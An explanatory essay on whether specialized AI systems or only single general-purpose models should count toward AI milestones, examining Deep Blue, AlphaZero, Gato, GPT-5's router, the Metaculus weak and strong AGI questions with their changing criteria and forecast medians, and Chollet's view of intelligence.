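# Specialized Systems and Single General Models in AI Milestone Criteria

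## What separates a specialized AI result from a general one?

An artificial intelligence (AI) milestone is a feat that forecasters try to date before any machine has managed it, such as beating the world chess champion or winning gold at a mathematics olympiad. A milestone criterion is the written rule for what an AI must do for the milestone to count as reached. Resolution is the ruling on whether and when a system met that criterion. A specialized, or narrow, system is designed or trained for one task or one narrow family of tasks. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can apply to many unrelated tasks without retraining it. Some criteria allow either kind of system while others allow only a general-purpose model, so readers learn very little from a forecast of "2030" unless they know which criterion it refers to.

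*Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, tells authors to define their terms, think through edge cases and leave little room for later disputes. It also recommends a test that it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A clairvoyant who read the question should be able to look into the future and say definitively whether the event took place. "Will an AI win olympiad gold by 2030?" does badly on that test, because the clairvoyant might see a program that can only write mathematical proofs earn the medal score and be unable to tell whether it counts. Metaculus strongly discourages changes once a question has opened, so the author has to decide beforehand what kind of system counts.

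### Deep Blue, a specialized success

In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Murray Campbell, one of its creators, and his co-authors Hoane and Hsu (2001) credited the win to a chess search engine on a single chip, many processors working in parallel, a search that looked further ahead along selected lines of play, a complex evaluation function (the formula that scores a position) and a database of grandmaster games. The machine held 480 of the custom chess chips (Hsu 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). Nearly everything on that list except the parallel computer is specific to chess. "Deep Blue only plays chess," Campbell said in AI Business' interview *25 Years Ago Today*, adding that even a small change to the rules would have meant building a new system.

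Deep Blue met any criterion of the form "a computer defeats the world chess champion in a match", but whether the win showed machine intelligence is a separate question. In Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*, the historian Thomas Haigh said that people in the 1950s considered chess a good test of machine intelligence. By the 1970s, he said, it was clear that the techniques behind ever stronger chess programs had nothing to do with general intelligence. On his account, the milestone had lost much of its meaning about twenty years before a machine reached it.

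### What "general" can refer to

People use "general" more loosely than "specialized". They apply it to a learning method, a trained network or a finished product, and an AI can be general in one of these respects but not the others.

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, is an example of a general method. It relies on a neural network, which is a large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers called weights; training is the process of setting them. AlphaZero's training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and the training procedure adjusts its weights toward whatever earns a reward. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the procedure, the network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each possible move, *p*, together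 with an estimate of how the game will end, *v*. A search program uses both to simulate many continuations and then picks the moves for both players. The weights start out random, so the early games are poor. But every finished game has a result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, and training then changes the weights *θ* so as to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

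Here (z − v)² shrinks as the estimate gets closer to the real result, and −πᵀ log p shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to *π*, the preferences from the search. The last term, c‖θ‖², discourages large weights.

Nothing in the formula refers to chess, and DeepMind ran the same algorithm, AlphaZero, with almost the same settings on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to the champion chess program Stockfish and eight to the champion shogi program Elmo, and it beat an earlier DeepMind program 60 to 40 at Go. The method carries over to a new game without the trained player. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that people designed different input and output layers for each game's network, and that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

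Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system, has general weights. Its design comes from language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* explains that a language model uses the words so far to calculate the probability of each possible next word. To write, the model picks a word based on those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the weights using a large amount of existing text, so that the words that actually came next get a higher probability.

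In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted pictures, button presses and robot arm movements into sequences of numbers, as is done with text, and trained one network of about 1.2 billion weights on 604 tasks. The network uses the context to determine whether to produce a word, a button press or a movement. With the same weights, it can chat, caption photographs, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

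Gato's breadth came with weaker performance. On a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the performance of a specialist for that task, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks. It reached the average human score or better on 23 Atari games, while an agent that Reed and colleagues trained only on Atari beat human scores on 44. Reed and colleagues thought that a larger network, or a different way of training it, might close the gap. Gato also depended on specialists, since its training data for simulated control tasks came from recordings of agents trained to be expert in particular environments.

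Reed and colleagues also expected that such an agent would need only a little extra data to learn further tasks. Training an existing model further on a chosen kind of data or task is called fine-tuning. It changes the model's weights, which makes models harder to count. Suppose a company fine-tunes one copy of a model on law and another on chemistry. The copies still share most of what they learned, but their weights now differ, so they would count as two models under a criterion that requires a single set of weights.

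A product can be general even when no single network inside it handles every request. Many users thought GPT-5 was one model when OpenAI released it in August 2025, according to Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and the user's explicit requests. Smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI planned to merge these abilities into a single model later. It trained the reasoning models by reinforcement learning, the same broad technique used to train AlphaZero to play chess, so the technique alone does not show whether a system is general.

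Each of GPT-5's main models could handle many subjects by itself. But a company could also build a router that sends chess positions to a chess program and equations to an algebra program, and customers might never notice. OpenAI called GPT-5 a "unified system", but in Metaculus's general-AI questions, as reproduced in Andy Matuschak's notes, "unified" excludes a set of sub-systems each built for its own task.

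People in the industry disagree about how much it matters whether a system is a single model. William Falcon, the head of the AI platform Lightning AI, told Goldman that he did not know whether something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would "literally be one set of weights", and that a collection of models would be fine with him. Aiden Chaoyang He, an AI researcher and company founder, considered the router a fallback for a company that could not train a single very large model. OpenAI's official definition of AGI does not settle the question, since it refers to "highly autonomous systems", in the plural, that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

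### One pair of results, different rulings

Suppose that in 2016 someone had asked when "a single AI" would defeat a champion program at chess and another at Go. A year later, AlphaZero's chess network beat Stockfish and its Go network beat DeepMind's earlier Go program. The wording of the question leaves unclear whether these two networks count as a single AI.

| What "a single AI" means | Ruling | Reason |
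|---|---|---|
| One learning method | Yes | The same algorithm trained both networks |
| One set of weights | No | Each network plays only its own game |
| One product | Not yet | Nobody has put the two networks behind one screen |

The third ruling is easy to reverse. A programmer could write a short script that checks whether the board is for chess or Go and calls the matching network. That would change "not yet" to "yes" without either network playing any better. Most people who ask such a question want to know about ability rather than packaging. On the one-set-of-weights reading, the question stays open until somebody trains a network that plays both games well, and nobody could infer from AlphaZero's victories how long that would take.

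Gato would meet a criterion that required one set of weights to caption pictures and play Atari games, but not one that also required specialist-level play at Atari. Breadth and performance are separate requirements, and a criterion can be strict about one while leaving the other vague.

### The olympiad as a milestone

Much of the argument about specialized and general systems has centred on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students. According to the IMO's *What is IMO?*, contestants face six problems from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, three on each of two consecutive days, with four and a half hours a day. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), participating countries propose the problems, a committee in the host country shortlists them, and a jury of team leaders picks the final six and approves the marking schemes. Contestants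 must write complete proofs without books, calculators or computers. A team's leaders and independent coordinators assess each solution separately, then agree on a whole number of points from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. If they cannot agree, the dispute can go up to the jury. About half the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3.

An olympiad gold medal reflects a contestant's rank among that year's students rather than a fixed level of skill. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated that about 8% of contestants win gold. Over the previous ten years, gold required full marks on five problems in seven of the years and on four in the other three. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. The exam also covers several subjects. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind program, solved 25 of 30 past olympiad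 geometry problems, but it could not have sat the whole exam because it did only geometry.

The regulations of the International Mathematical Olympiad are written for students, who may not bring a computer into the room, so anyone who uses the exam as an AI milestone has to write a separate rule about which machines may take it. The expected medal can depend on that rule. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI published one analyst's forecasts for two types of system. The analyst gave AlphaProof, a Google system that only does mathematics, a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results. For general-purpose language models, the analyst gave a 60% chance that at least one would solve three of the six problems, which would mean bronze or silver. If a question had asked only when "an AI" would win gold, forecasters would have had to guess whether a specialized system counted.

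## What do Metaculus's general-AI questions require of a single system?

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. Each lists four very different tasks and requires a single system that can do all of them. The easier question, number 3479, opened on 18 January 2020 as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Its author, who goes by Anthony, wanted a definition tied to existing benchmarks. He conceded in the original text that his definition was arguably less demanding than a separate question about human-machine parity. By March 2023, "weakly general AI" had replaced "artificial general intelligence" in the title, but the four tasks were the same.

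### Conversation, pronouns and school mathematics

Anthony chose tasks that he thought a typical college-educated person could complete easily. One is a Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The system must "reliably pass" a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. This was the medal that a yearly chatbot contest, founded in the early 1990s, reserved for the first program that judges could not tell from a person by text. Nobody ever won it, and the contest last ran in 2019, so somebody would now have to organise an equivalent.

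The nearest result is in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Judges held five-minute conversations and took GPT-4.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model told to play a persona, for the human 73% of the time. It is debatable whether five minutes is enough for a Loebner-type test. A commercial chatbot would also reveal itself as a machine if a judge asked for something dangerous and it declined in its usual stock phrases.

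Another task is a set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences containing a pronoun that readers need common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. The criterion is a score of 90% on a robust version such as WinoGrande, a large collection designed to be hard for systems that rely on word associations. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019), who made WinoGrande, fine-tuned a language model called RoBERTa on it. The model scored 90.1% on the original Winograd set but only 79.1% on WinoGrande, where people score 94%. By 2021, UNICORN, a model that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on a group of common-sense tests, had passed 90% on WinoGrande. General-purpose models took longer to reach 90%. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in March 2023 and Google's PaLM 2 scored about 91%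 two months later, both without fine-tuning on the test.

The mathematics task uses the SAT, an American college admissions exam. The system must reach the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an exam from around 2015 to 2020. It can use only images of the exam pages. OpenAI reported 700 out of 800 for GPT-4 in March 2023, but its testers supplied the questions as text and added pictures only where a question needed them. Later models read page images routinely. Rulings on exam results can still be slow. Metaculus' *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, a separate question with a deadline of 2025, had closed with forecasters putting the chance at 70% but was still unresolved at the end of 2024.

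### The limit on SAT exams

For the mathematics task, the original text also required that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems were "fair game" if they were arguably distinct from SAT exams. The limit was still in the March 2023 copy headed Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), but it is absent from the 2026 text. It had probably been removed by 6 January 2026, when a commenter called fergusq, replying to Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* (2026), listed the SAT task without any limit and complained that models had very likely seen most of the exams already. That complaint would make little sense if the limit still applied.

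Metaculus strongly discourages edits to open questions, but it does not appear to have published a reason for this change. The reason may have been practical. On the Manifold prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader guessed that all current language models had SAT questions somewhere in their training data, and added that nobody would bother to exclude them just to satisfy Metaculus.

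The limit stopped developers from training a system on hundreds of past papers until it learned the exam's patterns, then presenting the score as mathematical ability. But they could still build a pure mathematics specialist by training it on other problems. The limit affected general-purpose models most, because developers train them on huge collections of internet text that include past exams. The developer of a model trained on most of the public web could hardly prove that it complied, while the developer of a small algebra program with a carefully chosen training set could.

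With the limit gone, general-purpose models can compete, but a high score may partly reflect memory. A model that has seen the 2018 paper and its answers has an easier task than the students who set the 75th percentile did.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The remaining task is to learn the Atari version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game in which the player explores an underground pyramid. The system must learn from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms of the first level after less than 100 hours of real-time play.

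Montezuma's Revenge became famous among AI researchers because reinforcement learning did so badly at it. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program matched or beat a professional games tester on many other titles but scored zero on this one. In many Atari games, a program that presses buttons at random scores some points within seconds and can learn from them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, cross a platform, avoid a skull and climb again before reaching a key worth 100 points, and a single mistake can be fatal. Random play almost never gets that far, so the program has no rewards to learn from.

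OpenAI made the first large advance in 2018 with random network distillation, a method that rewards the program for reaching screens unlike those it has already seen. OpenAI reported that its agent periodically found all 24 rooms and finished the first level, but its standard training runs used about two billion frames of the game. At 60 frames a second, the 100 hours of play allowed is 21.6 million frames, so the agent used about 90 times the limit.

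Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs (2019), in *Go-Explore*, blamed earlier failures on two habits of exploring programs. A program might leave a promising area, lose the bonus for novelty there and never go back. Or it might try to go back while still making random moves, and die on the way. Their remedy was to remember good places and return to them before exploring further:

1. The program shrinks each screen to a coarse grey picture, 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades. Screens with the same coarse picture count as one place, or "cell".
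2. It keeps an archive of every cell it has reached, with the route it took and a saved copy of the game at that point.
3. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring those it has visited less often, and reloads the saved game.
4. From there it presses buttons at random for a while. It adds any new cell to the archive, and if it reaches a known cell by a better route, it replaces the old route.
5. Once it has a high-scoring route, it trains a neural network to play well even when the game behaves slightly unpredictably. Training starts near the end of the route and moves the starting point back step by step.

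Go-Explore needs the last step because a route is only a fixed list of button presses, and a small change in timing would make it fail. The trained networks averaged over 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous best. Ecoffet and colleagues then gave the program extra information about the game, such as the explorer's position, the room number and the keys he was carrying. The average then exceeded 650,000, and the best run scored nearly 18 million, compared with the human record of about 1.2 million.

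Go-Explore's results do not satisfy question 3479. Its networks play one game and cannot hold a conversation or sit the SAT. Training took billions of frames, which is too much playing time. Reloading a saved game is not one of the standard controls, and the highest scores relied on knowledge that the researchers had supplied. A later version, published in *Nature* in 2021, could train a network to find its own way back to a cell instead of reloading, but this did not solve the problem of playing time. The criterion also counts rooms rather than points, and a program can finish the first level without entering every room.

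General-purpose models have achieved little on this task. In January 2026 Colbourn thought it was probably already possible to train a single model to do it along with the other tasks, but observed that nobody seemed to be trying. The best-known results for such models come from slower games. In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, with an outside program feeding it information from the game's memory. Players can take as long as they like over each move in that game, but they have to time their jumps in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Since the 100 hours are measured in game time, a tester could presumably pause between frames while a slow model decides.

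The wording also leaves a loophole for specialized systems. As fergusq pointed out, a developer could first train a model on very similar games and then use less than 100 hours of play in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The criteria also don't specify whether a language model's training data may include maps and walkthroughs of the game's pyramid.

| Task | First system to do it, or come close | Specialized? | Has one general-purpose model done it since? |
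|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test, Loebner Silver type | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025; nobody won the prize | No | Only the five-minute version |
| 90% on Winograd schemas | RoBERTa on the original set, 2019; UNICORN on WinoGrande, by 2021 | Yes, by fine-tuning | Yes, PaLM 2 in 2023 |
| SAT mathematics, 75th percentile | GPT-4, 2023, with questions supplied as text | No | Yes for the score; the old limit on past exams is unproven |
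| All 24 rooms in under 100 hours | Random network distillation found all the rooms in 2018, with far more play | Yes | No public demonstration |

Specialized systems led on two of the tasks, the Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. General-purpose models followed on the Winograd schemas within a few years. The time limit has kept even specialized systems from meeting the full criterion for *Montezuma's Revenge*.

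### What "unified" rules out

Different systems have done or nearly done most of these tasks, so whether the criteria are met depends largely on the requirement that one system do them all. Anthony defines "unified" partly through examples of what an integrated system should be able to do, such as explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd schema, or report its progress and identify objects while it plays. He says the definition is meant to exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above" and to require a single system applicable to many problems.

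A system can match the definition's examples without meeting its purpose. For example, a company could connect a language model to a network that plays only *Montezuma's Revenge* and have the language model describe the screen. The combination could report progress and name every skull and key, as in the examples, yet it is plainly two sub-systems joined together. The definition does not mention weights, so it does not clearly exclude a product like GPT-5, whose separate models are each general.

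In January 2026, Colbourn and fergusq argued about the reverse case, a single network trained on exactly the listed tasks. Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to AGI development, had cited forecasts as evidence of a 10% chance of AGI that year. Fergusq replied that the tasks, apart from the Turing test, were narrow, and that a system could do them without being good at anything else. Fergusq added that it would not be surprising if a laboratory built such a system for the publicity.

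Colbourn answered that the point of four disparate tasks was that one unified system had to do them all without special training for only those tasks, and that such a system would implicitly be general enough for many others. Fergusq replied that the text does not mention special training. Someone could fine-tune GPT-5 on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same weights would then do everything, with no identifiable separate part for playing the game, and the model could still explain its answers, so on this reading nothing would have been "cobbled together".

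Colbourn replied by quoting the definition, including the words about a single system "applicable to many problems". That phrase is the best support for his side, since Anthony is unlikely to have meant a network that could do only the listed tasks. But the text gives no number of problems and no way for a judge to check. Fergusq concluded that if forecasters read the definition differently, nobody can use their combined forecast as evidence. Colbourn eventually conceded the point about training but argued that nobody was doing it.

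The question's wording supports fergusq's side better. It restricts how a system's parts fit together but barely restricts how the system is trained, especially now that the SAT limit is gone. The practical risk is smaller than fergusq's argument suggests, because it is harder to train a system specifically for open conversation than for a video game. A judge may ask about cooking, grief or last week's football, so a demanding Turing test would screen out most narrow networks. Fergusq accepted that the Turing test is not a narrow task but doubted that organisers would run it well enough, because the result depends so much on the judges and the human participants.

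According to fergusq, fine-tuning a network on one task probably makes it worse at unrelated ones. The fine-tuned GPT-5 in fergusq's example might therefore be less general than the original, yet meet a criterion for general AI that the original does not.

### Who decides, and from what date

Question 3479 can resolve through a direct demonstration or through a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system can meet the criteria. If people dispute the result, a panel of Anthony and two AI experts, whom he chooses in good faith, decides by majority vote.

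Under the developers' route, a company could state that its model can reach the 24th room of *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrating it, and the question might resolve on that statement if others found it credible. Companies have commercial reasons to make such claims. If rivals objected, Anthony's panel would have to decide what "unified" means, with only the definition to guide it.

The question resolves to the day the public first learned of the winning system and its capabilities, so a panel could meet in 2028 and choose a date in 2027. This makes it somewhat reasonable for forecasters to leave a little probability on past dates.

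### The stronger question and the tournament's version

Metaculus opened the second question, number 5121, on 23 August 2020. It asks for the first "general AI system", without "weakly", and the tasks need only be within reach of at least some humans. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the question, preserves an older version of the text with these requirements:

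- The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
- With suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
- It scores at least 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a question set by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 subjects, from law to virology.
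- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS with its first answer.

The definition of "unified" is almost the same, with the model car in place of the video game. The panel has more power here because it can resolve the question by vote even when there is no dispute. The other two routes to resolution are a demonstration and a developers' statement.

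This question has also lost a condition. A copy from 15 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, still requires an average of 90% but no longer requires at least 75% in each subject. That minimum tested breadth directly. Without it, a system could pass this part with 92% in 56 subjects and zero in the last, which averages just over 90%. The minimum was probably removed because of errors in the test. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked, so a system that knew the subject could still be marked wrong and miss the minimum. In both questions, the edit removed a condition that a very capable general model might have failed for reasons unrelated to ability.

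The robot task adds a kind of generality that question 3479 lacks, because one system must both talk and handle small parts. But a single successful assembly is enough, and fergusq's objection applies again because the criteria don't test abilities beyond those listed. The creator of another market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, worried that a rigid model that can't develop new capabilities for itself might still count. Traders put a 76% chance on the question proving too weak, but only a handful had taken part, for tiny stakes. The outcome also depends on whether the creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

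The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament drew its criteria from both lists. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament over four months in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term questions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, lists the criteria for the first "unified AI system": passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, showing high competency on questions from diverse fields and on APPS interview problems, and learning *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours. The criteria do not require a robot to assemble a model car.

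The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. On 31 October 2022, when the tournament's forecasts closed, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in 2028 and the stronger version, which also requires a robot, in 2040. The tournament's list of tasks looks harder than Metaculus's weak one and probably easier than its strong one, but both tournament medians were later than both Metaculus dates. The choice of forecasters evidently affected the dates at least as much as the choice of tasks. The samples were small, with at most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answering, and forecasting ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

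Participants also estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. If the probability rises evenly between those years, it passes 50% around 2077, about 17 years after their date for the unified system. They seem to have thought that a machine could complete the list long before Bostrom affirmed that AGI exists. But one team cited Gato, DeepMind's network for 604 tasks, as a reason to expect earlier dates, noting that the median for Metaculus's weak question had moved six years closer during 2022.

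### Why the median moved later

The community median is the date by which Metaculus forecasters collectively see an even chance of resolution. The early readings below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published no later than July 2023, and from Hadshar. The March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki, and the rest come from Metaculus.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI (3479) | General AI (5121) |
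|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| About a year before The Decoder's article | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| The Decoder's article, 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | No reading |
| 4 November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | No reading | September 2032 |
| Latest reading, 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

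The fall up to 2023 fits the rapid improvement of language models. Although models kept getting better after that, the weak question's median moved later by almost two years, but not steadily. An earlier, undated reading with 1,516 forecasters was 12 November 2027, and the July 2025 reading, with 1,663 forecasters, was 2 May 2027. Other readings from 2026 were as late as 23 August 2028.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. In July 2025 Metaculus forecasters put a 25% chance on resolution by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. Suppose December passes without a result and nobody changes their mind about the later years. The early 25% disappears, and the remaining 75% has to be rescaled to make a whole. Write F(t) for the original probability of resolution by date t. The new median is the date at which

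(F(t) − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.5

which gives F(t) = 0.625. That is halfway between the old 50% and 75% marks, or roughly November 2028 if the probability rises evenly between them. The median would thus move about a year and a half later without any new pessimism about AI. By that standard the latest figure, September 2027, is early, so forecasters must have become more optimistic about the years ahead.

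The weak question's particular tasks could also explain part of the delay. Traders on the Manifold market for 2025 gave *Montezuma's Revenge*, the unified-system requirement and the SAT limit as reasons to bet against weak AGI. Better language models do little to meet a criterion that depends on somebody training one to play an old Atari game. The tasks cannot explain the whole delay, because the stronger question has neither the game nor the SAT, and its median still moved later by 20 months between The Decoder's article and November 2025, compared with 22 for the weak question. Elapsed time should also affect the stronger question less, since its median was further off and less of its probability would have fallen in the years that had passed. Some forecasters probably became more cautious, or the newcomers were more cautious than those already there. The weak question had 747 forecasters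 at the time of The Decoder's article and about 1,700 by late 2025, but these totals do not show which of the two happened.

If the SAT limit had been the main obstacle, removing it should have moved the weak question's median forecast earlier. No such shift appears in these readings, but the date of the edit is uncertain, so other changes could have hidden one.

Between November 2025 and the latest reading in 2026, the median date for the stronger question moved 31 months earlier and the weak question's two months earlier. This narrowed the gap between them from more than five and a half years to just over three. Forecasters' growing confidence about capable general systems had much less effect on the weak question, which still requires *Montezuma's Revenge*.

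## Should a specialized system count toward a milestone?

Whether a specialized system should count would not matter for a task so demanding that only a general intelligence could do it. Any machine that did the task would be general, so there would be no need to mention generality in the criterion. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that chess at the highest level was such a task.

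### Chess without general intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter predicted that any program that could beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent and as moody as people. He imagined one turning down a game: "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He reasoned that real intelligence depends on the ability to step outside a set of rules and look at it as a whole, and that a program with this ability could not be confined to chess.

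The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, considered the prediction "thoroughly disproved" even before Deep Blue won its 1997 match. The machine had lost to Kasparov the year before, but it could already beat almost anyone else. It could only produce the next move, and could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

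Hofstadter changed his view of chess but not of intelligence. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said in a 1996 New York Times report, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He compared Deep Blue's play to flying without flapping wings. In the same report, AI pioneer Herbert Simon disagreed. He thought Deep Blue deserved to be called a thinker because it could discard useless lines of play as well as calculate quickly.

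Davis defended part of Hofstadter's idea. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, finding the machine's weaknesses and steering play toward them. Davis allowed that a later program might overcome this advantage within chess, as one did a year later, but he thought that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more adaptable than one who cannot. That may well be true, but the prediction was still wrong, because a task that is easier with general intelligence can still be possible without it.

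People later made a similar claim about the mathematics olympiad. In *AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called cubefox recalled that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought olympiad problems might be "AGI complete", meaning that only a general intelligence could solve them, and pointed to Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as evidence against this. AlphaProof learned by the same algorithm as AlphaZero, so anyone who calls a Go program narrow should call AlphaProof narrow too. Given these cases, a forecaster should not assume that a hard task will exclude specialized systems, and the criterion has to require generality if it matters.

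### Skill that developers can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why chess misled people about machine intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using general abilities that they could have used to learn something else. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a human, but not in a machine, which can reach the same skill without those abilities.

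According to Chollet, developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or by supplying more training data, which he calls experience. Deep Blue's developers relied mainly on priors, such as the formula for scoring positions, while AlphaZero's relied on experience from games it played against itself. In both cases, the playing strength partly reflects what the developers supplied.

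Chollet contrasts skill with generalization, which is the ability to handle situations that differ from those a system has already met. It comes in degrees. A program that recognises cats in photographs it has never seen generalizes a little. A car that could cope with any road and any weather, including situations its designers had not foreseen, would generalize much more broadly. At the far end is a person who can take up an entirely unfamiliar kind of task. His measure of intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights and technical terms, it is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

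generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is high when the test differs greatly from what the system has prepared for. A chess program that needed millions of practice games gets little credit, because the score is divided by the amount of practice. Someone who learns a new board game in an afternoon and plays it decently that evening gets a lot of credit.

Chollet concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. This is stricter than Metaculus's requirement of a unified system. A single network trained on SAT questions, pronoun puzzles and *Montezuma's Revenge* might count as unified, but its skill at those tasks would come from training on them and so would not demonstrate intelligence by Chollet's standard.

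Chollet also uses this reasoning to answer the common complaint that critics of AI keep moving the goalposts. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a computer did something clever, critics said it was not really thinking. Chollet replies that people were confusing a process with its product, because the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who worked out how to make it. In his view, the milestones were wrong from the start because people had set them by thinking about human players.

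Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the objection that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Developers could also make a system skilled at ARC by training it on thousands of similar puzzles. Chollet warns that winning entries in machine-learning competitions are often too specialized to work on the real problem behind the contest. The objection weakens the case for ARC as a milestone more than it weakens his argument about chess.

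### Two views of olympiad geometry

In early 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry2, its second geometry program, had solved 42 (84%) of the 50 olympiad geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024. This looked like gold-medal performance, since the average gold medallist solves about 82% of such problems. In their essay *AlphaGeometry2*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Davis called the work impressive but objected to almost every general conclusion people had drawn from it.

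Marcus and Davis wrote that AlphaGeometry2 is "nowhere close to being a single general-purpose learning architecture". It combines many specialized components, some of them ordinary handwritten mathematical software. People also had to translate the problems into its notation first. When DeepMind tried automatic translation, it worked for 30 of the 50 problems, so a fully automatic system could have solved at most 60% of them. The notation also cannot express some simple geometry questions that good high school students could easily answer. Marcus and Davis thought that these gaps made a headline such as "This AI Just Figured Out Geometry" false.

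They do not insist on a single network. They expect future AI to be more modular and welcomed AlphaGeometry2 as a step in that direction. They object to the limited range of what current systems can do, and argue that even the best general chatbots combined with AlphaGeometry2 would fall far short of a mathematically talented student. A rule that excluded systems made of several parts would therefore not address their objection.

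Greg Burnham of Epoch AI was more concerned with what observers could learn from a result. Before the 2025 olympiad, he wrote that success by such a specialized system in a field as constrained as geometry would reveal little about general AI. But he said nearly the same of general-purpose language models, which tend to convert geometry problems into coordinates and work through pages of algebra. He thought even a gold medal for AlphaProof might be uninformative if that year's problems could be solved by routine work without creativity.

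Burnham's test therefore doesn't exclude specialized systems. He wanted to know whether a machine had solved a problem that required a new idea, and he would have been impressed if AlphaProof had. The drawback is that somebody has to read and judge the proofs, whereas a medal is easy to check.

### The case for accepting any machine

If a haulage company can buy a machine that drives lorries more safely and cheaply than people do, it has no reason to care whether the machine can do anything else, and the drivers lose their jobs either way. If a milestone is a particular piece of work, a machine that does the work has reached it. Chollet accepts this, calling task-specific performance a "perfectly appropriate" measure when handling the task as specified is the whole purpose of the system.

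AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, uses criteria of this type in its surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The plural "machines" allows a different machine for each task.

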